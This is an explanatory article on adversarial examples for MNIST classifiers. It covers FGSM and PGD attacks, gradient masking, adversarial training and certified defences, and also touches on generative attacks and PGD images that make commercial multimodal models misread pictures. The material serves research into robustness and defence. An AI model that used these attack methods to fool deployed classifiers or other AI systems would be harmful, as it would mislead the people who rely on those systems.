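# Certified and adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, and the generative attacks that exposed the limits of their robustness

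## MNIST, small-change attacks and what a robustness figure means

An image classifier can come with a mathematical proof that no small change to a given picture will alter its answer. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) attacked two such networks with handwritten digits generated from scratch. The networks misread digits that people mostly read as intended. The proofs remained correct because they covered only small changes to existing images, and a digit generated from scratch need not be close to any of those.

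### The digits and the classifier

Both the proofs and this attack concern MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits that has been a standard machine learning benchmark since the mid-1990s. LeCun, Cortes and Burges split it into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in *The MNIST Database*. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, each from 0 (blank paper) to 255 (full ink). Papers on robustness usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, and every distance below uses that scale.

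The original scans were pure black and white. Grey levels appeared only when the dataset's makers resized the digits to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and smoothed their edges, so most pixels are close to 0 or 1. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images to their writers and found that 48 employees of the US Census Bureau wrote nearly half of the test set, while high-school students wrote the rest. The employees' digits are very tidy and add little to classifiers' error rates.

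MNIST is close to solved as a reading task. In LeCun and colleagues' list of results, a simple linear classifier misreads 12 per cent of the test images, and a committee of 35 neural networks from 2012 misreads 0.23 per cent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people recognise essentially all of the digits, whereas a fair number in another digit collection look unrecognisable. This matters here because an answer counts as wrong when it differs from how people read the digit.

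An MNIST classifier takes the 784 pixel values of an image and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, written θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on an image x with true label y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

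An attacker can use the same method in reverse, holding θ fixed and changing the image to increase the loss. If this works, the result is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a classifier give an answer people would call wrong.

### Measuring a small change

Judging whether a change is small requires a measure of distance between images, and three are in common use. Suppose a four-pixel image changes from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0.3, 0, 0.6, 1). The first pixel increases by 0.3, the third decreases by 0.4, and the other two stay the same.

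| Distance | What it measures | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any pixel | max(0.3, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| L2 | Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| L0 | The number of pixels changed | first and third | 2 |

The letter ε stands for the largest distance an attack may use. Under L∞ with ε = 0.3, an attacker may change all 784 pixels by up to 0.3 each, but may not make the four-pixel change above, because it changes one pixel by 0.4.

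A change to an image can be small under one distance and large under another. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within an L∞ budget of 0.3 but gives an L2 distance of 8.4, which is 0.3 times the square root of 784. Turning a single blank pixel fully black gives L0 and L2 distances of only 1, but the L∞ distance is also 1, far outside a budget of 0.3. A good result under one distance therefore doesn't show that a network is robust under another.

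Robustness figures rest on the assumption that a change within ε leaves the true label alone, so choosing ε requires a judgement about what people can still read. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defended an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST by pointing out that its images are "essentially binary", with each pixel amounting to ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits after changes of that size. The budget cannot usefully exceed 0.5, because an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could read, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

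### What the attacker may do and know

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the changes the attacker may make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8.

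An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. Attacks are usually norm-bounded, which means the altered image must stay within ε of a given test image under one of the distances above. Most work on MNIST assumes white-box access, where the attacker knows the network's complete design and all its parameters. A black-box attacker knows less, and may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues take the white-box assumption from computer security, where designers do not count on keeping a system's workings secret.

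Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to keep to a defence's stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example built under an L∞ limit may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defence. They place the work of Song and colleagues in this category, and Song and colleagues said much the same of their own results. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited". They defend using them anyway, arguing that a network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, although one that withstands tiny changes may still fail under realistic ones.

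### Two gradient attacks

With white-box access an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. It holds one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets darker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For each pixel, the attacker finds whether more ink or less ink raises the loss, then moves the pixel by the full ε in that direction. The size of each gradient entry doesn't matter. An L∞ limit lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so there is no reason to change any pixel by less.

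Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success by considering a score that is a weighted total of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. For 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work on them too. With ε = 0.25, a simple MNIST classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test images, and a neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent. Mądry and colleagues later found that an ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, was 99.2 per cent accurate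 on clean digits and 6.4 per cent accurate under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts a gradient measured at the starting image over the whole distance ε. If the loss curves along the way, the step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and measures the gradient afresh before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image back inside the allowed distance whenever a step leaves it. Under L∞, the projection keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. If a pixel is 0.50 in the original image and ε is 0.3, it has to stay between 0.20 and 0.80, so a step that takes it to 0.805 ends at 0.80. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point within ε = 0.3 of the original image. An attacker can also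 repeat the run from many starting points, and needs only one of them to work.

### Two bounds on one number

Researchers want to know a network's worst-case accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly whatever an attacker does within ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

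Researchers put an upper bound on a network's robustness by running attacks and counting the images it still classifies correctly. This figure, called the robust accuracy, can be too high but not too low, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example that a better attack would find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

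Certificates give a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within ε of a given image alters the classifier's answer. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. It may be lower than the true robust accuracy because a proof method can fail on an image that is in fact safe.

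In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly. It still classifies 90 correctly under every available attack, and 70 of those 90 have certificates.

| Images | Result at the chosen ε |
|---|---|
| 70 | Right, with a certificate |
| 20 | Right, no attack has succeeded, no proof exists |
| 8 | Right until an attack changes the answer |
| 2 | Wrong before any attack |

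The worst-case accuracy is somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent, because the 20 images in the second row have been neither successfully attacked nor certified. A stronger attack might succeed on five of them and lower the upper figure to 85, and a sharper proof might certify ten and raise the lower figure to 80, without any change to the network.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained an MNIST network and certified that no attack within ε = 0.1 could cause more than 35 per cent error on the test set. PGD caused 16 per cent error at the same ε, so the network's worst-case accuracy was between 65 and 84 per cent. Both bounds apply only to one distance measure, one ε and one fixed set of labelled images, so they do not limit the error on digits drawn or generated afterwards.

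### Gradient masking

The upper figure depends on the strength of the attacks used to measure it, and some defences defeat attacks without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a network might first round every pixel to the nearest tenth. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. A change of 0.3 still passes through the rounding and may still flip the answer. Researchers call it gradient masking when gradient-based attacks fail in this way even though adversarial examples exist. In the invented case, gradient masking might raise the 90 to 97 without making the network any more robust. It could not raise the 70, because a certificate doesn't depend on whether any attack succeeds.

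An attacker can get around a masked gradient by using another network's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that needs no access to the target's internals. The attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, alters images to fool the substitute, and submits those images to the target. After 800 queries, with ε = 0.3, this attack fooled an MNIST classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19 per cent of the altered images.

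Masking turned out to be common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences, all presented as robust to white-box attacks, from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Another is an attack that falls short of 100 per cent success with no limit on ε, when the attacker should always succeed because they can replace the image altogether.

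Despite these warnings, gradient masking is still among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). For that defence, a plot of the loss around an image showed a surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

### Generators and latent codes

FGSM and PGD start from an existing image, whereas the attack of Song and colleagues starts from a generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. They trained the generator against a second network, which learned to tell real digits from generated ones while the generator learned to fool it. The generator also takes a label, so its output is x = g(z, y), where z is the latent code and y is the digit wanted. With y fixed at 3, different codes should give different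 3s. An attacker can then leave the generator unchanged and adjust z until the classifier errs, much as PGD adjusts pixels. The resulting image has no original from which to measure ε and no recorded label. Because the generator may not produce the digit requested, people have to confirm that the image is a 3.

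## 2017: adversarial training holds 89 per cent on MNIST

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its training images, generated afresh at each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with one-step FGSM attacks, but their networks remained defenceless against attacks that took several steps. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues published a version that used PGD, a multi-step attack. Their MNIST network correctly classified 89.3 per cent of the test images under the strongest attack they tried, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

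### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues changed what goes into the average. For each image x with label y, they took the highest loss that any allowed change δ could cause, and then looked for the θ that made the average of these worst cases as low as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

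E is the average over images and their labels, and S is the set of allowed changes, which here can alter each pixel by at most 0.3. Suppose one choice of θ gives an average loss of 0.01 on clean images and 5 under the worst attack, while another gives 0.05 and 0.3. Ordinary training would produce the first, and training with the min-max objective would produce the second.

A low enough worst-case loss would guarantee robustness. When the loss is below 0.69, the true digit has more than half the probability, so the network classifies the image correctly. If the highest loss over all allowed changes to an image is below 0.69, none of those changes can fool the network. However, Mądry and colleagues could only approximate the highest loss with PGD, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

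### The training loop

For MNIST, one round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and pick a random starting point within 0.3 of each.
2. Hold θ fixed and run PGD from those points for 40 steps of 0.01.
3. Replace the original images with the altered ones, but keep the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

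The next round attacks the updated network, because images that fooled it before the update may no longer do so. Each update therefore requires 40 extra gradient computations per image. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide, so where a run ends depends partly on its random start. Mądry and colleagues used only one start per image in each round, since every image comes up again later in training with a new start.

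The gradient in step 4 treats the attack as fixed, but the worst attack changes with θ, so it isn't obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. The loss is at its maximum at the worst attack, so a slight shift in the attack makes no first-order difference, and the gradient there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and a network trained with PGD has neither. The loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

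The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues also trained a large network on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It was 95.1 per cent accurate under FGSM but 0.0 per cent accurate under PGD, because it had adapted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

Network size also matters. Very small MNIST networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they ended up giving the same answer for every image. The network that reached 89.3 per cent had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units.

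### How close PGD comes to the worst attack

The loss around an image has many separate peaks, and each PGD run climbs only one of them. If some peaks were far higher than the rest, training against PGD could leave the network open to an attacker who found them. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, so the runs had reached different altered images with similar losses.

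From this they conjectured that a network resistant to PGD should also resist all other first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power. They accepted that the loss might have a few isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

Restarts still strengthen the attack, even though the runs reach similar losses. One run of 100 steps left the MNIST network with 91.8 per cent accuracy, and 20 runs per image reduced it to 89.3. For an image near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the network's answer.

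| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3 |
| Best attack built on a different network | 95.4 |

An ordinarily trained network of the same design had fallen to 6.4 per cent under FGSM alone. CIFAR-10 proved much harder, and the best network there fell from 87.3 per cent on clean images to 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD, with ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is a loss of 41.5 points, while the MNIST network lost 9.5 under changes nearly ten times as large. Adversarial robustness is still largely unsolved outside MNIST. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD on public image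 models to make pictures that commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread.

### The public challenge and later attacks

Mądry and colleagues invited others to lower the MNIST figure. In *mnist challenge* (2017) they released the training code and the network's design, kept the trained weights secret, and asked for altered copies of the 10,000 test images with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The best entry in this black-box round reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76 per cent. It used AdvGAN, which trains a generator to produce the small changes.

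They released the network's weights in October 2017 and opened a white-box leaderboard. The first entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62 per cent. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack lowered it to 88.79 in August 2018, and a later refinement reached 88.06. The last record, set in August 2021, was 88.00, so nearly four years of attacks on a fully public network had found adversarial examples for another 162 of the 10,000 images. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022.

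Few defences from the period held up as well under later attacks as the network of Mądry and colleagues. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every network and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 published models. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10 points below the published figure, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25 per cent to zero. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 89.62 to 88.50 per cent.

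Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused most of this loss of accuracy. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that push the classifier's scores towards a wrong answer. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019) used it to reduce the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25 per cent, when the best white-box attack had reduced it to 88.13. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56 per cent, while none of the gradient-based attacks got it below 90.57.

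A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a warning sign of gradient masking, so PGD was probably missing some adversarial examples on this network. The effect is small under L∞, since all later attacks combined lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It is much larger under L2, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of their paper that PGD had badly overestimated the network's robustness there.

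Adversarial training produces no certificate, so the leaderboard puts the worst-case accuracy at 88.00 per cent or less and sets no lower limit.

### An exception among broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences, and adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on gradient masking. Their attacks left it with 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in line with the original paper. They did not attack the MNIST network, because they tested each defence only on the hardest dataset it covered, but they noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run every check for gradient masking on their list. The other defence, a variant of adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of only 16 per cent at half that ε, compared with over 70 per cent for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

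Thermometer encoding shows how the other defences failed. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Like rounding, this leaves PGD without a gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack cut the encoded network's accuracy from 50 per cent to zero at ε = 0.031. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80 per cent, but that network had trained against a weak attack. A stronger attack showed that the true figure was at most 30 per cent, worse than adversarial training alone.

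Two of the broken defences used generative models to clean up an image before classifying it. One of them, PixelDefend, searches for the most probable image close to its input. Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46 per cent to 9 per cent. Its creators included Song and Kushman, who later wrote the generative attack on MNIST.

The other, Defense-GAN, replaced each MNIST digit with the nearest image its generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce adversarial examples close to real digits, which a perfect search for the nearest image would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN's search was imperfect and disrupted some of these examples, so Athalye and colleagues built a second attack, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

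### The threshold filters

Adversarial training is thus a real defence on both datasets, but it does much better on MNIST. To find out why, Mądry and colleagues looked at the weights of the MNIST network, which is small enough to inspect.

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights, adds up the results, shifts the total by a constant and replaces negative values with zero. This last operation is called ReLU. The robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight responds to one pixel at a time, so for a pixel of value x its output is

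ReLU(αx − β) = max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. This is a threshold: every pixel value below β/α gives zero. A second network, trained from different random starting weights, ended up with the same kind of filters.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3. That is below the threshold, so the output stays at zero and the attack on that pixel has no effect. A fully inked pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, which is still above the threshold, but its output drops from 0.5 to 0.2. One such filter therefore protects blank pixels completely but inked pixels only partly.

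Two filters with different thresholds can protect both dark and bright pixels. The difference ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5) is 0 for pixels below 0.45 and 1 for pixels above 0.55, so 0 and 0.3 give the same result, as do 0.7 and 1. The three filters in the trained network had different thresholds, so later layers could combine them in this way.

Mądry and colleagues also found changes in the later layers. The second layer had fewer non-zero weights than usual, with larger values. The final layer's biases, the constants added to each digit's score, were strongly uneven. The researchers suggested that some digits are easier to attack than others, and that the network had become less likely to predict those digits.

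### Why MNIST suits the defence

Thresholds work on MNIST because few pixels lie near the middle of the range. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), over 80 per cent of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6 per cent lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attack with ε = 0.3 can change the rounded values of only the pixels in that middle band, about 47 of the 784.

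Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a standard network with no adversarial training, and an iterated version of FGSM caused at most 11.4 per cent error, close to Mądry and colleagues' result. But rounding alone doesn't fully match adversarial training. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used a wider set of attacks to reduce a similar network's accuracy to 64 per cent. Natural photographs have pixel values across the whole range, and Tramèr and colleagues knew of no comparably simple trick for them.

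This protection cannot extend to ε = 0.5. As ε grows, the highest value a blank pixel can reach and the lowest value an inked pixel can reach move closer together, and at 0.5 they meet, so an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier paper that had reported 70 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. Their own network's accuracy dropped sharply just past ε = 0.3, the value used in training, possibly because its learned thresholds fit that one value.

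If thresholds explain the result, building them into a network should make the compute-heavy adversarial training unnecessary. Mądry and colleagues tried adding by hand the features they had found, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Rounding succeeded where these networks failed, plausibly because it removes changes to inked pixels, while a ReLU threshold passes them on. The hand-built networks would then have needed later layers that could cope with those changes.

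Built-in thresholds did help in another setting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that putting them in front of a simple MNIST network significantly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust.

Thresholding each pixel protects against small changes to pixel values, but an attacker can alter a digit in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the test digits by 20 degrees. The rotation alone caused less than 5 per cent error, but adding the iterated FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 reduced accuracy to 65 per cent for both their rounding network and that of Mądry and colleagues. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

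## 2017 to 2018: proofs that no small change can fool the network

Attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues set an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy but no lower limit. In late 2017 and early 2018, two groups trained MNIST networks with proven lower limits. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no attack at ε = 0.1 could push their network's error above 35 per cent. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved a limit of 5.82 per cent for theirs at the same ε. Both groups calculated an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do, then trained the network to make that limit small.

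### The margin an attacker has to overturn

To change the answer, an attacker has to raise some wrong digit's score above the right digit's. Let g(x) be the right digit's score minus the score of one wrong digit. An image has a certificate if g stays positive for every allowed change and for each of the nine wrong digits.

Exact solvers for the lowest value of g existed in 2017, but they could take hours on one image for a network with a few hundred hidden units, and training would require an answer at every step. Both groups instead computed a number guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum. If that number is positive, the image has a certificate. If it is negative, either an attack exists or the estimate is too cautious, and the calculation doesn't show which.

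*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a test with false negatives but no false positives. One proof is therefore enough, so it makes sense to try several methods on the same image. On one MNIST network, a fast method certified 14 per cent of the images, a slower one certified 22 per cent, and the two in sequence certified 36 per cent.

Raghunathan and colleagues also had a reason to prefer an overestimate of the worst-case loss during training. Adversarial training lowers the loss under the attacks it finds, which may be well below the worst-case loss. The optimiser can then end up with networks on which the attack merely fails to find the adversarial examples. When training uses an overestimate, a looser estimate means a higher training loss, so the optimiser tends to avoid networks for which the estimate is loose.

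### Bounding the gradient

Raghunathan and colleagues started from the linear classifier, where the minimum has an exact formula. The margin is g(x) = w · x plus a constant, where w holds the right digit's weights minus the rival's. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so pixel j costs ε|wⱼ|. Ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, the result is

min g(x′) = g(x) − ε‖w‖₁

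where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The amount lost, ε‖w‖₁, is the same shift that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM. An image has a certificate exactly when its margin is larger than that.

In a neural network the gradient ∇g plays the part of w, but it varies from point to point. FGSM relies on the gradient at x alone, which can be small even if the slope is steep a short distance away. Raghunathan and colleagues added up the gradient along the whole straight line from x to x′. Every point on that line is within ε of x, so

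g(x′) ≥ g(x) − ε · max ‖∇g(x̃)‖₁

where the maximum runs over all x̃ within ε of x.

Finding this maximum is intractable in general, so they considered only networks with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i receives pixel j with weight Wᵢⱼ, applies a ReLU, and contributes to the margin with weight vᵢ. The ReLU's slope sᵢ is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, so the margin's gradient with respect to pixel j is the sum of Wᵢⱼvᵢsᵢ over all hidden units.

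Which units are on together depends on the image. Raghunathan and colleagues ignored that dependence and let every slope take any value from 0 to 1, which can only raise the maximum. They also replaced the absolute values with a second set of unknowns: the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers is the largest total one can get by multiplying each by some tⱼ between −1 and 1. This gives a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem whose objective multiplies unknowns in pairs:

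Q = max Σᵢⱼ tⱼ Wᵢⱼ vᵢ sᵢ, with every sᵢ in [0, 1] and every tⱼ in [−1, 1]

The margin then satisfies g(x′) ≥ g(x) − εQ. Computing Q is difficult because it closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues adapted a well-known method for computing an upper bound on MAXCUT's answer.

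They first rescaled the slopes to run from −1 to 1. They then put the number 1, all the t's and all the s's into one vector y, and formed the matrix P of all products of two entries of y. The objective is then a weighted sum of the entries of P, written ⟨M, P⟩, where the matrix M depends only on the network's weights.

A table built this way has diagonal entries of at most 1. It is also positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀPz is never negative for any vector z. Finally, it has rank one: its rows are all multiples of a single row. The rank condition is what makes the problem hard, so Raghunathan and colleagues dropped it and kept the other two. What remains is a semidefinite programme, which standard software can solve:

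S = ¼ · max ⟨M, P⟩, over positive semidefinite P with diagonal entries of at most 1

The candidates still include every genuine table of products, so S is at least Q, and g(x′) ≥ g(x) − εS is a valid bound.

Dropping the rank condition can raise the maximum. For example, if a, b and c are numbers between −1 and 1, the largest possible value of −(ab + bc + ca) is 1, reached when a = b = 1 and c = −1. The relaxed problem allows the entries of the table to be dot products of vectors with length at most 1. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise dot products of −½, so the relaxed maximum is 1.5.

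The number S does not depend on the image, so Raghunathan and colleagues had to solve only one programme for each of the 45 pairs of digits, each taking about ten minutes. After that, certifying an image takes only a subtraction.

### Making the bound trainable

Solving semidefinite programmes at every training step would still be far too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues avoided this with duality, which turns a maximisation into a minimisation over new unknowns. Give each entry of y a number cₖ ≥ 0. Then, for every choice of these numbers,

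max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ cₖ

D is the length of y, which is 784 + 500 + 1 = 1,285 for a network with 500 hidden units. The matrix diag(c) has the entries of c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ⁺ of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue, or zero if all its eigenvalues are negative.

The proof starts by subtracting diag(c) from M, which reduces the weighted sum by Σ cₖPₖₖ. This reduction is at most Σ cₖ because no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1. The rest of the sum is at most the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c) times the sum of P's diagonal entries, which is itself at most D. Any choice of c gives a valid bound, and the best choice makes the two sides equal.

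The c's can therefore be trained like ordinary parameters. Each step adjusts them and the network's weights together to lower the usual classification loss plus a weighted sum of the bounds. Finding the top eigenvector of one matrix per pair of digits takes the most computation. Raghunathan and colleagues cut the work from 45 matrices to 9 per step by picking one digit at random and updating only its pairs. The bound was available throughout training and was almost as good as the one from solving the programmes in full.

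The trained network misclassified 4.2 per cent of the clean test images, and its certificate guaranteed that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35 per cent. PGD alone raised the error above 35 per cent on two networks trained with simpler penalties on large weights. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had 11 per cent error under PGD, compared with 16 per cent for the certified one. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that their results fell short of those of Mądry and colleagues more because their network was small than because the bound was loose.

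### Enclosing the reachable outputs

Wong and Kolter developed a bound that also works for deeper and convolutional networks. They considered the set of all score vectors an attacker can reach:

Z(x) = { scores of x + δ : no pixel of δ larger than ε in size }

The set of score vectors an attacker can reach has a complicated, non-convex shape. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger convex set that is easier to search. If the right digit scores highest at every point in the larger set, it also scores highest at every point the attacker can reach.

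The complicated shape comes from the ReLUs. Suppose a hidden unit's input, before the ReLU, lies between ℓ and u for all allowed changes to the image. If ℓ and u are both positive, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and if both are negative it outputs zero. In either case it is linear and needs no approximation. If the range includes zero, Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line of the ReLU with a triangle. For input a and output z, the triangle is

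z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

For ℓ = −1 and u = 2, the last condition is z ≤ 2(a + 1)/3, and the triangle has corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The triangle allows only the correct output at inputs −1 and 2, but at input 0, where the true output is 0, it allows any output from 0 to 2/3.

That slack can add up to a false alarm. For example, two hidden units can compute exactly the same thing, with the next layer subtracting one from the other. The true difference is always zero. But the triangles constrain each unit separately, so at input 0 they allow one unit to output 2/3 while the other outputs 0, and the bound must include a difference of 2/3.

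With the triangles in place, all the constraints are linear. The lowest margin over the enlarged set can then be found with a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. If the lowest margin is positive for all nine rivals, this gives a certificate.

### One backward pass instead of a linear programme

Solving a linear programme with a variable for every unit nine times per image was too slow for training. But any feasible solution of its dual gives a safe lower bound, and Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

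The calculation can be followed without the general theory. For the unit with range −1 to 2, the ReLU lies between two parallel lines:

(2/3)a ≤ z ≤ (2/3)a + 2/3

The proof starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. If a unit's weight is positive, a low output reduces the margin, so the proof uses the lower line. If the weight is negative, a high output reduces the margin, so the proof uses the upper line. A unit with a weight of 3 contributes at least 2a, and one with a weight of −3 contributes at least −2a − 2.

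In both cases the ReLU has become a straight line of slope u/(u − ℓ), here 2/3, and the negative weight adds a fixed penalty of 2. Units that are always on pass their weight back unchanged, and units that are always off pass back zero. Multiplying by the layer's weights then carries the calculation back to the previous layer. Once it reaches the pixels, the margin has a linear lower bound, and the exact formula for linear classifiers finishes the job:

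J(x) = w · x + b − ε‖w‖₁ − Σ |ℓⱼ| · max(0, −μⱼ)

Here w holds the weights that arrive at the pixels and b collects the constants. The last sum runs over the units whose range includes zero, and μⱼ is the weight on unit j multiplied by that unit's slope. In the example with weight −3, μ is −2 and ℓ is −1, so the penalty is 2. If J is positive for all nine rivals, the image has a certificate.

The ranges ℓ and u must be computed first. For the first hidden layer, the linear formula gives them exactly. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter ran the same backward calculation, treating each unit in turn as the output. This step took the most computation because it needs roughly one pass per pixel and one per hidden unit whose range includes zero.

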